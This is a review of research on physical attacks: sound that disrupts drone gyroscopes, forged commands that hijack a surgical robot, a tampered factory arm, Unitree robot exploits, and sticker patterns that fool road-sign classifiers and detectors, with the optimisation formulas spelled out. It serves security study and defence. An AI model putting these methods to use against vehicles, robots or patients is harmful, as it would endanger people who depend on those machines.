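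Comparing sensors is most useful when the second sensor measures the same thing in a way that the attack can't affect. For example, in *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) attacked a method that lets a vehicle work out its position by comparing successive lidar scans. False points made the estimated position drift. Their defense compares this estimate with one from inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. A laser doesn't affect those sensors, so a sudden difference between the two estimates is a good reason to distrust the lidar. The researchers report that the defense accurately detected the attacks and reduced the drift.

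The same check can't detect a hidden pedestrian, because inertial sensors measure only the vehicle's own movement. These sensors can also be attacked, as researchers had already shown by using sound to disturb the ones in drones.

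## Attacks on drones, surgical robots and factory arms, 2015 to 2017

Drones, surgical robots and factory arms all control their movements by feedback. Software compares the requested movement with the movement that the sensors report, then drives the motors to reduce the difference. In its simplest form, the signal to a motor is

*u* = *K*(*r* − *y*)

where *r* is the requested position or speed, *y* is the measured one, and *K*, the gain, determines how strongly the motor responds to the difference. Engineers choose the formula and tune the gain, so this part of the machine needs no learned model.

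Between 2015 and 2017, researchers attacked each term of this formula on a different machine. A South Korean group used sound to falsify *y* in drones, a group at the University of Washington altered *r* on its way to a surgical robot, and a group in Milan changed *K* in a factory arm.

### Sound against drone gyroscopes

A drone with several rotors needs constant correction to stay level, because the rotors are never exactly alike. It detects unwanted rotation with a gyroscope, a chip containing a tiny mass that vibrates back and forth along a line. When the drone rotates, the Coriolis effect pushes the mass sideways with a force

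*F* = 2*mv*Ω

where *m* is the mass, *v* is its speed along the line, and Ω is the drone's rate of rotation. The chip measures the sideways movement and calculates the rotation from it.

The gyroscope measures rotation correctly only if nothing else pushes its mass sideways. Like a playground swing, the structure has a natural frequency at which small, well-timed pushes build up into a large movement, an effect called resonance. Sound consists of rapid changes in air pressure, so a tone at that frequency can supply the pushes, and the chip then registers rotation while the drone is level and still. Engineers already knew that noise could make gyroscopes inaccurate, and usually set the natural frequency above the range of human hearing to avoid interference from everyday sounds. Unlike false lidar echoes, which imitate the signal the sensor is meant to detect, the tone exploits a response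 to sound that the gyroscope isn't meant to have.

In 2015, Son, Shin and colleagues at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) tested whether an attacker could exploit resonance. For *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors*, they placed an ordinary speaker 10 cm above each of 15 gyroscope models and played tones up to 30 kHz. Seven models resonated, which is probably an undercount, because the manufacturers' data sheets list resonances for five of the other eight.

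The three vulnerable models from STMicroelectronics resonated mostly at audible frequencies. Their readings on the two axes that a drone uses to stay level fluctuated 4 to 31 times as much as in silence. The other four, from InvenSense, resonated at ultrasonic frequencies. Son and colleagues write that in these four, sound affected only the axis that measures the drone's heading. Their measurements support this for three of the models, but the fourth model's readings fluctuated on all three axes.

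The researchers built two drones that ran open-source flight software to see what false readings do in flight. For each axis, the software calculates a correction using a formula much like the one above, with the pilot's command as *r* and the gyroscope reading as *y*. It also subtracts a term proportional to how quickly the reading is changing, which normally prevents overcorrection. When the false readings are large and change rapidly, both parts of the calculation become so large that the pilot's command has little effect. The software did not check whether the readings were plausible. It only kept each rotor command between a fixed minimum and maximum, and during the attack the commands kept jumping between these limits.

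The first drone lost control and crashed in all 20 trials. In a flight the researchers recorded in detail, it dropped as soon as the tone began, could not climb until the tone stopped, and then climbed normally. The second drone was unaffected. Its gyroscope resonated only on the heading axis, and Son and colleagues point out that the drone also had a magnetic sensor to measure its heading. That sensor may have helped, and a wrong heading would also be less likely than a false tilt to bring a drone down.

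The speaker in these flights was attached to the drone, 10 cm from the gyroscope. Son and colleagues did not test a greater distance in the air, and calculated the range instead. Sound from a small source weakens with distance according to

*L*(*d*) = *L*(*d*₀) − 20 log₁₀(*d*/*d*₀)

where *L* is the loudness in decibels at distance *d*, and *d*₀ is a distance at which the loudness is known. They found that about 108.5 decibels was enough to make the first drone crash. By the formula, their own speaker could do this from about 17 cm. A loudspeaker that produces 140 decibels at 1 meter could do it from

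*d* = 1 m × 10^((140 − 108.5)/20) ≈ 37.6 m

This figure is only an estimate of what might be possible. It assumes that the loudspeaker reaches 140 decibels at the gyroscope's resonant frequency and stays aimed at a moving drone, while a speaker attached to the drone doesn't need to be aimed.

Surrounding the gyroscope with foam is a cheap defense. The researchers tested foam, paper, acrylic and aluminum, and report that such barriers reduced the effect on one gyroscope to 24, 16 and 60 percent on its three axes. In their simulation, the rotor commands no longer reached both their maximum and minimum once the false readings fell below 37 percent of their recorded strength. A barrier might therefore have protected the first drone from this speaker, but a louder speaker could offset the reduction. Foam can also trap heat and disturb other sensors.

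In *Un-Rocking Drones*, a later study from the same institute, Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2023) point out that shielding and circuit changes require new hardware, so they can't be applied directly to existing drones. The researchers aim instead to recover the true sensor values. They also list attacks that produce a false reading chosen by the attacker. These go further than the 2015 attack, which could bring a drone down but not steer it.

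No learned model was involved in the 2015 attack. The flight software worked exactly as its programmers intended, but with false measurements.

### Commands to a surgical robot

The Raven II is a research robot with two surgical arms that a surgeon operates from a console. The console sends the robot about 1,000 numbered messages a second over a network, and the robot sends back video and touch feedback. Developers hoped to use such robots in disaster areas and on battlefields, where part of the connection might be wireless and open to outsiders. In an earlier field trial, a team had controlled a Raven in the Mojave Desert over the internet, with a drone relaying the signal over the last part of the connection.

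In *To Make a Robot Secure*, Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015) tested what an outside attacker could do on the network between a surgical robot and its console. They connected an extra computer to that network. Twenty engineering students then used the robot to move rubber blocks across a pegboard, a simplified version of a standard exercise for surgeons.

Some attacks required no understanding of the messages. When the researchers shuffled messages or discarded some of them, the arms moved jerkily. With 55 percent of individual messages missing, users could still operate the robot but had trouble grasping blocks. With 90 percent missing, the robot was almost unusable for small, precise movements.

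Delays were also disruptive. The researchers delayed both commands and feedback by amounts that varied from message to message. The table shows how many seconds three participants took to complete the task.

| Added delay | Person A | Person B | Person C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 33 | 65 |
| About 100 ms | 100 | 100 | 137 |
| 0–200 ms | 118 | 72 | 292 |
| 100–250 ms | 520 | 87 | 555 |
| 100–500 ms | 361 | 154 | 350 |
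| 400–600 ms | 248 | 620 | 261 |
| 300–700 ms | 632 | 745 | 229 |

Bonaci and colleagues write that delays made the task take five times as long on average, but the figures in the table show nearly seven times as long (310 seconds with delays, 46 without). The researchers thought the delay of 100 to 250 milliseconds had the most severe effect, and most of the ten people who rated the difficulty found it the hardest. However, the average time was longer with the delay of 300 to 700 milliseconds. Only three people were timed, which is too few to rank the delays but enough to show that each delay slowed the work considerably.

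The researchers also changed the commands themselves. They altered positions and rotations, made the grippers open instead of close, and inverted the movements of both arms. The five participants knew that an attack might come but not when, and one apparently did not notice it. All five finished the task and adapted within about 1.5 seconds, even to fully inverted arms, although combinations of changes made people drop blocks or trigger an emergency stop. This is harmless on a pegboard, but a gripper open at the wrong moment for 1.5 seconds during an operation could injure a patient. Small changes in position were the least noticeable, so they might be the most dangerous.

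The researchers took over the robot completely without blocking the surgeon's messages. Like the unauthenticated service in the Jeep, the robot accepted messages from any sender, and it followed those with the highest sequence numbers. The researchers read one message to learn the current number, then sent their own messages with higher ones. The robot treated the gap as ordinary message loss and from then on ignored the surgeon's commands as out of date.

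They could also stop the robot by misusing its safety system. The Raven II's software halts the robot if it receives a command to move too fast or into a forbidden area. A single forged command of this kind stopped the robot, and repeating the command kept anyone from restarting it. The automatic stop makes accidents less likely but gives an attacker an easy way to interrupt an operation.

Encryption keeps outsiders from reading a message, and authentication lets the receiver verify who sent it and whether anyone has changed it. Together, they would have prevented the takeover, the forged emergency stops and the altered commands, as long as the attacker did not have the keys. They would not have prevented the delays or losses, because a computer on the route can hold back or discard messages it can't read. Bonaci and colleagues propose monitoring the connection for these problems and raising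 an alarm. Encryption also would not help if the attacker controlled the console, but the researchers expect access to both ends to be strictly monitored.

In the researchers' tests, encrypting the data took about 3 megabytes of extra memory and no noticeable processing power. They ran these tests on a separate computer, so memory and processing use on the robot itself could differ. They recommend that every robot on a public network authenticate all messages, but they expect that encrypting and authenticating the video would slow it down too much.

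Without such protection, an attacker could alter what the surgeon sees or feels, and the surgeon would harm the patient by responding correctly to false information. Bonaci and colleagues consider this attack harder to carry out than the others, but also harder to detect. They do not report any test in which they altered the content of the feedback.

The surgical robot also had no learned model to deceive. The surgeon decided what to do, and the robot converted those decisions into joint movements. *Raven* (2019), a review of research with the platform, reports that remote control was still the main way to operate surgical robots and that work on autonomous surgery was limited.

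### The settings and display of a factory arm

In 2017, Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues, from the Politecnico di Milano and the security company Trend Micro, took over a factory robot made by ABB. *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* describes a six-jointed arm in a safety cage, a controller that plans and drives its movements, and a handheld unit with a screen for operating the robot. The installation cost about $75,000.

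The researchers assumed an attacker who could reach the controller over a network but had no valid password. They found programming errors that let an outsider run commands, and built-in passwords that were the same on every unit of the model. Like the Jeep's second chip, the controller also did not require its software to be digitally signed. The researchers combined these weaknesses to gain full control.

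The number of factory robots an outsider could reach is uncertain. In two weeks of searching public indexes of internet-connected devices, Quarta and colleagues found 28 entries for robots from major manufacturers. Five were for ABB robots, but the researchers counted only three distinct ABB controllers, so the number of robots may be below 28. They did not try to connect to any of the robots. Most factory robots are on internal networks, where an attacker would first have to compromise another computer.

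The arm's gains are stored in a settings file. For the main experiment, the researchers halved one of the first joint's gains and made the arm move in a straight line. The joint then corrected errors in its position less strongly and more slowly, and the tool strayed just under 2 mm from its normal path.

The researchers did not make anything with the arm, so it is an inference that the attack would spoil products. A two-millimeter error might not matter when stacking boxes but could ruin a machined part. A slightly misplaced weld in a car body could pass unnoticed and fail on the road. The arm would still be running the correct program, so an operator looking at the screen would have no obvious reason to suspect a problem.

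To show how an attack could endanger workers, the researchers loaded altered software onto the arm's handheld unit, which then displayed "motors off" and manual mode while the motors were on and the robot was in automatic mode. In automatic mode, the arm runs stored programs unattended, whereas in manual mode it moves only while an operator holds down a safety switch. People who saw the false display might reasonably think it safe to approach, and an attacker could start a program while someone was standing next to the arm.

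The emergency stop on this model was wired electrically, so the altered display did not disable it. But a worker who believed the motors were off might react too late. Quarta and colleagues were more worried about YuMi, an ABB robot that works beside people without a cage and switches between manual and automatic mode in software. They had no YuMi to test and based this concern on an analysis of its code.

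The altered path and the false display were separate experiments, although an attacker with full control could combine them. The researchers also prepared false calibration settings intended to make the arm damage itself, but did not test them because of the cost and danger. A technician who normally operated the robot reviewed the settings and agreed that they would be destructive. That opinion is weaker evidence than the measured change in path.

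ABB confirmed the vulnerabilities and patched or mitigated all of them before the paper appeared, but factories often postpone installing updates to avoid downtime or new faults. *Security of controlled manufacturing systems in the connected factory*, a follow-up to the experiment, describes such machines as legacy systems whose designs treat other components and the network as trusted.

Quarta and colleagues also surveyed 50 robotics experts and received 20 answers. Only 47 percent of respondents considered a cyberattack on an industrial robot realistic. The researchers acknowledge that the sample is too small to represent the industry, but it suggests that some users had not thought much about the risk.

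The attacks on the arm changed settings and text in a machine that followed a program written in advance rather than a learned model.

### Unitree robots in 2025 and 2026

Similar weaknesses have since turned up in walking robots. On September 20, 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published UniPwn, a Bluetooth attack on the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1, all made by the Chinese company Unitree. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes it as the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid that the magazine knew of. The models all had the flaw because they shared software, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-35027*, the official record of the flaw.

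Owners use Bluetooth to connect these robots to Wi-Fi. The robots encrypted this exchange, but the keys were built into their software, and Makris had already published them. Anyone nearby who had the keys could pass as an authorized user. The robot then put the Wi-Fi details into a system command without checking them, so an attacker could add commands that ran with full privileges.

Unitree's robots checked who sent a message, which the Raven II had failed to do, but the check was useless once the keys were public. The keys were built in, a weakness they shared with the ABB controller's passwords. Encryption protects a robot only if outsiders can't obtain the keys, which is why Bonaci and colleagues had suggested that staff at each end agree on a secret by phone or text message.

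Makris and Finisterre warned that an infected robot could search for others in Bluetooth range and infect them automatically. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* says any real spread would depend on how owners configure, update and use their robots. The published demonstration only restarted a robot. The researchers had first contacted Unitree in May 2025, but the company stopped replying in July. Nine days after they published the attack, Unitree said it had finished most of the fixes and would release them soon.

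In August 2026, the researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two more flaws, this time in the G1 EDU. Either could give an attacker control of the computer that runs the robot's motors and camera. One attack starts over Bluetooth and requires a key specific to the robot, but Unitree's online service gave out that key without checking who owned the robot. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), the company fixed this in July 2026.

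Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots and tested whether one robot could infect another. He tried this only with two robots in the same room, according to *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), a report in the Russian security magazine Хакер. This is better evidence for robot-to-robot infection than the 2025 warning, but it doesn't show that an infection would spread through a large group. SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot* (2026) reports that nobody has confirmed whether the new flaws affect other Unitree models.

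None of these attacks deceived a learned model. An attacker who controls the computer that runs a robot's motors does not need to mislead its AI, for example by placing written instructions in its view. Unitree had prepared fixes for most of Laflamme's findings, but in early September 2026 it was still unclear whether owners could install them.

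## Road signs altered to fool image classifiers, 2016 to 2018

An attacker changes a road sign's appearance so that an image classifier mislabels it. Unlike the attacks on the Jeep, the drones and the robots, this attack depends on an error by a learned model. In early 2016 it was unclear whether this would work on a real object, because researchers had until then given adversarial examples to models as digital files.

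### From digital files to printed photographs

One simple way to make such a file is the fast gradient sign method. In a white-box attack, the attacker can calculate for every pixel whether making it lighter or darker would push the model further from the correct answer. He then changes every pixel by the same small amount *ε* in the harmful direction:

*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ₓ *J*(*x*, *y*))

Here *x* is the image and *y* its correct label. *J* is the loss, which measures how far the model's output is from a given label, and ∇ₓ*J* describes how the loss changes with each pixel. Each pixel changes only slightly, but the changes add up inside the model. Iterative versions repeat the calculation in smaller steps.

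In July 2016, Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio tested whether such changes still work when the image is printed. They printed adversarial images, photographed the prints with a phone, and gave the photographs to Inception-v3, a standard image classifier, which misclassified a large fraction of them. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, the prints also fooled an open-source phone app that used a different model, but they seem to work only directly in front of the camera and with small variations in light, distance and angle.

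*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) followed the 2016 set-up with a newer phone and found that plain digital attacks stopped working once printed. Attacks calculated to account for the printer and camera, however, fooled the classifier with changes of at most 16 out of 255 brightness levels, in many cases every time. How well a plain digital attack survives printing therefore probably depends a lot on the equipment.

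### Why the road seemed to offer protection

Graese, Rozsa and Boult (2016) argued in *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks* that most attacks would fail simply because a car's camera never captures a sign perfectly. They took 10,000 adversarial images of handwritten digits, all of which fooled their network, and altered them slightly, as a scanner or camera would. After a shift of one pixel, the network labeled 65 percent of the images correctly. A combination of shifting, noise, blur and cropping raised this to 80 percent, and converting the images to pure black and white raised it to 99 percent.

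Graese and colleagues mention a misread stop sign as one danger, but they tested only 28-by-28-pixel images of digits. Converting an image to black and white also suits scanned checks better than street scenes. More importantly, these adversarial images were not designed to withstand shifting or blurring.

Printing an altered image adds its own errors, which Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues measured in *Accessorize to a Crime*, a 2016 paper on attacking face recognition. Their digital attacks changed each pixel of a face by 1.7 on average, while printing and scanning an altered image introduced an average error of 22.9. They therefore made larger changes and confined them to the frames of a pair of eyeglasses, which they printed for about 22 cents. The three people who wore such frames avoided recognition in at least 80 percent of their photographs. They stood at a fixed distance from the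 camera in a room without outside windows, conditions much easier for an attacker than those on a road.

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues tested how distance affects such attacks in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. They altered pictures of stop signs to fool a traffic sign classifier, printed them on ordinary paper, and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 meters. They tested the photographs with YOLO, a popular object detector, rather than with the classifier. The table shows how many of the attacks no longer worked on the photographs.

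| Attack designed for the classifier | Failed at 0.5 m | Failed at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 70% | 22% |
| Iterative version | 60% | 67% |
| Search for a minimal change | 90% | 100% |

Lu and colleagues concluded that such attacks don't work across a range of distances. The last row fits this conclusion, although some of those attacks may have failed because they were designed for a different model. In the first row, however, most of the fast gradient attacks still worked at 1.5 meters. The researchers' explanation is that a pattern works best at one distance, and that the patterns in this test were fairly coarse, so they showed up better from farther away. YOLO recognized only 30 percent of the 30 unaltered prints at 1.5 meters, so each figure in that column probably comes from only about nine images.

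Lu and colleagues also attached altered signs to a real stop sign and drove toward it with a camera on the windshield. The software misread a sign in two frames and labeled it correctly in the rest. A car could ignore such errors by taking a majority vote over many frames. But the researchers left open whether someone could construct a pattern that fools the software from most viewpoints. If not, they expected adversarial examples to become "a curiosity with little practical impact". Their experiment did not test this, because they had calculated each pattern from a single picture.

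### One pattern for many views

Within weeks of each other, two groups presented methods for altering physical objects to fool image classifiers. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced Expectation Over Transformation, which searches for a single change that works on average across a range of viewpoints and distortions. The researchers also used it to make 3D objects that fooled classifiers when photographed.

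The other group, Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, applied a similar idea to road signs in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2017) and called their method Robust Physical Perturbations. The conference version was *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018).

In the basic digital attack, the attacker looks for the smallest change *δ* to one image *x* that makes the model *f* produce a chosen label *t*. The road sign method instead looks for the *δ* that solves

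minimize *λ*‖*M* · *δ*‖ + NPS + E[ *J*( *f*(*xᵢ* + *Tᵢ*(*M* · *δ*)), *t* ) ]

The mask, *M*, is a grid the size of the image, with a 1 wherever a sticker may go and a 0 everywhere else. Multiplying *δ* by *M* removes every change outside the stickers. This is necessary because an attacker on the road can change only the sign, while a digital attack can change the whole picture, including the trees and sky behind it. To decide where the stickers should go, the researchers first ran the search over the whole sign with a penalty that favored changing only a few pixels. The changes clustered where the classifier was most sensitive, so they put the stickers there and ran the search again.

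The first term, *λ*‖*M* · *δ*‖, penalizes large changes. ‖*M* · *δ*‖ measures the overall size of the change, and *λ* sets how much that size counts against the other terms. Raising *λ* makes the pattern fainter, but a camera on the road may not pick up a faint pattern. For their stickers, the researchers tried to make the change look like ordinary vandalism rather than make it invisible.

NPS is the non-printability score, which Sharif and colleagues had introduced for their eyeglasses. It penalizes colors that a printer can't reproduce:

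NPS = Σ_p̂ Π_p |*p̂* − *p*|

Here *p̂* stands for each color in the pattern and *p* for each color the printer can make. For every *p̂*, the formula multiplies together its distances from all the printable colors. If *p̂* is printable, one of those distances is zero, so the product is zero and there is no penalty. A color far from every printable color gives a large product.

The last term is the average loss, written E, over many pictures of the sign, *xᵢ*. Some are photographs taken from different distances and angles and in different light, while others are copies that a computer has cropped, brightened or otherwise altered. *Tᵢ* adjusts the pattern to the sign's position in each picture, so the stickers tilt with the sign. *J* measures how far the classifier's answer is from the attacker's label *t*, such as "Speed Limit 45". This method lowers the loss for the attacker's label, whereas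 the fast gradient method raised the loss for the correct label.

For example, suppose one pattern has a loss of 0.1 at 10 feet but 4 at both 20 and 40 feet, while another has a loss of 1 at all three distances. An attacker who used only the photograph from 10 feet would choose the first pattern. Averaged over the three distances, the first pattern has a loss of 2.7 and the second a loss of 1, so the search selects the second, which is less effective at 10 feet but more effective at 20 and 40 feet.

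An attacker then prints the result and attaches it to the sign, which needs only a color printer and a camera. Each different kind of sign requires a new search. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) explored simple stickers that go in the same place on every sign.

### The classifiers and the tests

Evtimov and colleagues knew of no public classifier for American road signs, so they trained one on photographs of 17 common types. The set contained 4,597 images, including 500 stop signs, all resized to 32 by 32 pixels. The classifier was right on 91 percent of the test images. They trained a second classifier on German signs but replaced the German stop signs with American ones, because they had no German stop sign to experiment on. It was right 95.7 percent of the time.

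The laboratory test used 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet and from 0 to 60 degrees. A view counted as a success only if the classifier gave the altered sign the attacker's label and labeled the unaltered sign correctly from the same position. The second condition excluded errors the classifier would have made anyway. The first classifier tested recognized the unaltered signs in every position.

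For the drive-by test, the researchers mounted a phone on a car and filmed the sign from about 250 feet away until they had passed it. They drove on a straight track at speeds between 0 and 20 mph, then cropped the sign from every tenth frame and classified it. Using every fifteenth frame made no significant difference. At a steady 20 mph, the approach takes about 8.5 seconds, so taking every tenth frame from a phone that records 30 frames a second would provide about 26 images. Each drive-by percentage is therefore probably based on a few dozen images.

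In one attack, the researchers covered the sign with a full-size printed copy that contained faint changes. In others, they put stickers resembling graffiti or black and white abstract art on a real stop sign.

| Alteration | Classifier | Attacker's label | Laboratory | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, subtle poster | first | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Stop sign, abstract-art stickers | first | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
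| Stop sign, graffiti stickers | first | Speed Limit 45 | 66.67% | not tested |
| Right-turn sign, subtle poster | first | Stop | 73.33% | not tested |
| Stop sign, abstract-art stickers | second | Speed Limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

These results answer Lu and colleagues' question by showing that a single pattern can fool a classifier from most of the positions tested, including from a moving car. But the differences between the percentages are less meaningful than they look. With 15 laboratory views, each view is worth 6.67 percentage points, so the second classifier's 80 percent means that the attack failed in three views. Its higher score in the drive-by test is no reason to think that movement helps the attacker.

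The abstract-art stickers fooled the first classifier in every laboratory view, but sometimes only narrowly. A classifier assigns a confidence to each possible label and outputs the label with the highest confidence. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, the first classifier gave "Speed Limit 45" a confidence of 0.37 and "Stop" 0.31. Its confidence in the wrong label never rose above 0.79. The attack on the second classifier failed to produce the attacker's label in three views, but when it worked, confidence in that label was usually higher, ranging from 0.55 to 0.99 across the other twelve views.

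On the right-turn sign, the researchers changed only the arrow and raised *λ* to keep the change faint. The classifier mislabeled the sign in all 15 views, but only 11 of the labels were the one the researchers wanted. Of the other four, three were "Added Lane", another warning sign, and one was "Yield". No label had a confidence above 0.52.

The researchers also tried the method on household objects and Inception-v3, the classifier from the 2016 printing experiment. The classifier labeled a microwave with stickers on it as a phone in 9 of 10 views. It labeled a coffee mug with stickers as a cash machine in 10 of 14 views and as a pitcher in the other four. This is evidence that the method does not depend on a small classifier trained by the attackers, although the mug was never more than 32 inches from the camera.

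### The graffiti stickers and an approaching car

The graffiti stickers fooled the classifier in 10 of 15 views, and four of the five failures were at 5 feet. Because a car approaches a sign from far away, the one-third failure rate understates how well the attack would work on the road.

| Distance | Views | "Speed Limit 45" | Other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 40 feet | 7 | 7 | none |
| 10 feet | 3 | 2 | "Stop" once |
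| 5 feet | 5 | 1 | "Stop" three times, "Yield" once |

A car that encountered these views in order would get seven wrong labels before the first "Stop", at 10 feet. At 20 mph, it would cover those 10 feet in about a third of a second. The lidar tests used a braking distance of 20 meters from 60 km/h. At the same deceleration, a car going 20 mph needs about 19 feet to stop, so the correct labels would come too late.

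A majority vote across frames would not help either. Lu and colleagues expected the classifier to read most frames correctly, especially the early ones, in which case a vote would remove the occasional error. With the graffiti stickers, the wrong label has the majority throughout, so a vote would discard the few correct readings. A car could give more weight to the latest frames, but based on these figures it would still recognize the stop sign too late.

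The same researchers later saw a similar pattern with detectors. In *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*, a 2017 blog post on that work, Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues report that the detectors found the altered stop sign only when the camera was about 3 to 4 feet away, which they consider too close for a vehicle to act effectively.

The graffiti example supports only limited further conclusions. At 30 mph, with the same braking, a car needs about 42 feet to stop, which is farther than the longest viewing distance in the laboratory. The researchers tested only the poster and the abstract-art stickers when they drove toward the sign from 250 feet. The drive-by figure of 84.8 percent also does not show where along the approach the classifier got the sign right, which would matter more for a car than the total.

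The angles are also a problem, because all the laboratory views from more than 20 feet were head-on, and a stop sign stands beside the lane. If the sign is 10 feet to the side of the camera's path, the camera views it at about 14 degrees from 40 feet back and about 22 degrees from 25 feet back. But that camera never gets within 5 feet of the sign, so most of the failures in the table would not occur on such a road.

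The distance at which stickers failed varied between tests. The abstract-art stickers tested on the second classifier failed at 5, 10 and 15 feet, all at an angle, while those on the mug failed only at 24 inches or more, toward the far end of the range tested. Evtimov and colleagues suggest that the graffiti may have done worse partly because of mismatches in the regions it covered.

### Access, cropping and the missing car

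All these results come from white-box attacks. The researchers defend this choice by arguing that an attacker who can query a system can usually build a similar model, and that a defense should hold even against an attacker who knows everything. The second reason is a good one for research on defenses, but they had not tested the first, and in the conference version they call it an open question whether the method works without white-box access. Kurakin's prints fooled a phone app, which makes this more plausible, but those attacks involved different patterns and a different model.

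The researchers also cropped every image by hand, so that the sign filled the picture much as it did in the images they had used to design the stickers. In a car, a detector would have to find the sign first, and its crops would be less regular. To estimate the effect, they repeated the abstract-art attack with partly random crops that contained most or all of the sign.

| Result with partly random crops | First classifier | Second classifier |
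|---|---|---|
| The attacker's label | 70% | 60% |
| Any wrong label | 90% | 100% |

With the hand-made crops, the attacker's label had appeared in 100 and 80 percent of the laboratory views. Irregular crops therefore weaken the attacker's control over the label much more than they help the classifier recognize the sign. An attacker who wants a car to speed up may need a particular label, but one who wants it to drive through an intersection may be able to use any label that does not make it stop.

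The tests also did not include an automated vehicle. Tech Policy Lab's *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Modules* (2017), a summary from the University of Washington, describes the question as whether altering a sign could make an autonomous vehicle's computer misclassify it. The experiments used the researchers' own classifiers. A human drove the car, which only carried the phone, and no software used the labels to decide whether to brake.

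Evtimov and colleagues conclude that defenses should not rely on distance, angle and other physical noise to stop adversarial examples. Their tests support this for classifiers that receive a well-cropped sign, but they left attacks on detectors to later work. In the later paper *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Song, Eykholt and colleagues tested a printed poster on a detector it was not designed to fool. The poster fooled the detector in 85.9 percent of video frames in the laboratory, but in only 40.2 percent outdoors.

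## Whether altered signs fool vehicles on the road

The sticker tests of 2017 showed that a classifier can mislabel a stop sign in an image already cropped to the sign. A car's software must first find the sign using a detector. In 2017 and 2018, researchers at the University of Illinois and the group that ran the sticker tests disagreed about whether an altered sign could also fool a detector.

### Finding a sign in a whole scene

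The Illinois group had already attacked a detector directly in its July 2017 paper. Besides altering pictures to fool a classifier, Lu and colleagues altered 100 pictures of stop signs so that the YOLO detector would report nothing, then printed and photographed them. From 0.5 meters, YOLO found 65 percent of the unaltered prints and 29 to 57 percent of the altered ones, depending on the method. From 1.5 meters, it found 28 percent of the unaltered prints and 27 to 33 percent of the altered ones, so the alterations no longer made any difference. The researchers attributed this to the patterns being too fine for the camera to pick up from farther away.

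*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, October 2017) tested two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the sticker group's own photographs and videos. Both detectors found the stop sign in every photograph. In the videos, they found the altered signs about as well as the ordinary ones. The paper gives no counts because the researchers thought the effect was too strong to need a statistical test.

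They explain the result by the way detectors work. Faster R-CNN proposes boxes that might contain an object and then labels each one, while YOLO divides the picture into a grid and predicts boxes and labels near every cell. Neither places its boxes exactly. The usual measure of a box's accuracy compares it with the true outline of the object:

overlap = area inside both / area inside either

A detection often counts as correct if its box overlaps the true box by at least 0.5, measured as their shared area divided by their combined area. A square box of the right size still reaches 0.5 when it is shifted sideways by a third of its width, because the shared area is then 2/3 of a box and the combined area is 4/3. A sticker pattern that works only on a well-centered sign could easily fail when the box is that far off.

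The sticker group's classifiers also received images of only 32 by 32 pixels, while each YOLO prediction uses at least 64 by 64, so an attacker may have to change more pixels to fool YOLO. A detector can also use the sign's surroundings, which a close crop removes. Finally, cropping and resizing a sign cancels much of the effect of distance and angle, so Lu and colleagues doubted that the sticker tests had shown much about either.

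The objection about cropping is only partly right, because the stickers still produced wrong labels most of the time when the sticker group used less regular crops. The October result is also weaker evidence about detectors than it may seem, because the sticker group had designed its patterns for two small classifiers, and nobody had yet tried to make them work on YOLO or Faster R-CNN. The result shows only that these patterns did not carry over to detectors. Lu and colleagues claimed only that there was no evidence yet of a physical sign that could fool a detector.

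Two months later, three of the four researchers produced that evidence themselves. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, searched for a pattern that would lower Faster R-CNN's stop-sign score across many frames of video:

minimize (1/*N*) Σᵢ max_b *φ*(*b*)

Here *N* is the number of frames, *b* is a box the detector proposes in frame *i*, and *φ*(*b*) is that box's score for "stop sign". The search uses the highest-scoring box in each frame because one high-scoring box is enough for the detector to find the sign.

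Tiny changes could fool the detector in a single picture, but a pattern that worked at many distances and angles required large ones. Changing only part of the sign rarely worked. When three printed patterns were tested on a real stop sign from a moving car, two had little effect overall. With the third, most extreme pattern, Faster R-CNN detected the sign in 78 of 209 frames, compared with 151 of 205 for a smaller, ordinary sign nearby. Of the 78 detections, 48 came from close range with the sky behind the sign. A printed sign could therefore fool a detector, but only with changes that people would easily notice, and less reliably up close.

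### The sticker group's reply

In 2018, Song and colleagues adapted the sticker method to object detectors. One detector, YOLO v2, divides a picture into 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each, 1,805 in total. To hide a stop sign, the attacker has to keep the sign's score below the detection threshold in every box, so the search for a sticker design also lowers the sign's highest score in any box.

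The researchers also placed and rotated the sign at random during the search, because their early patterns failed as soon as the sign moved to a different part of the picture. The original method produced patterns that looked pixelated and lost their effect with distance, so the researchers penalized sharp differences between neighboring pixels to make the patterns smoother.

The researchers put either a full-size poster or two rectangular stickers on a stop sign, then filmed it from 30 feet away until it left the camera's view. They designed the poster and stickers to fool YOLO v2, and then ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN. The table shows how often each detector missed the sign.

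| Detector | Alteration | Missed indoors | Missed outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | Poster | 202 of 236 frames (85.6%) | 156 of 215 frames (72.5%) |
| YOLO v2 | Stickers | 210 of 247 frames (85.0%) | 146 of 230 frames (63.5%) |
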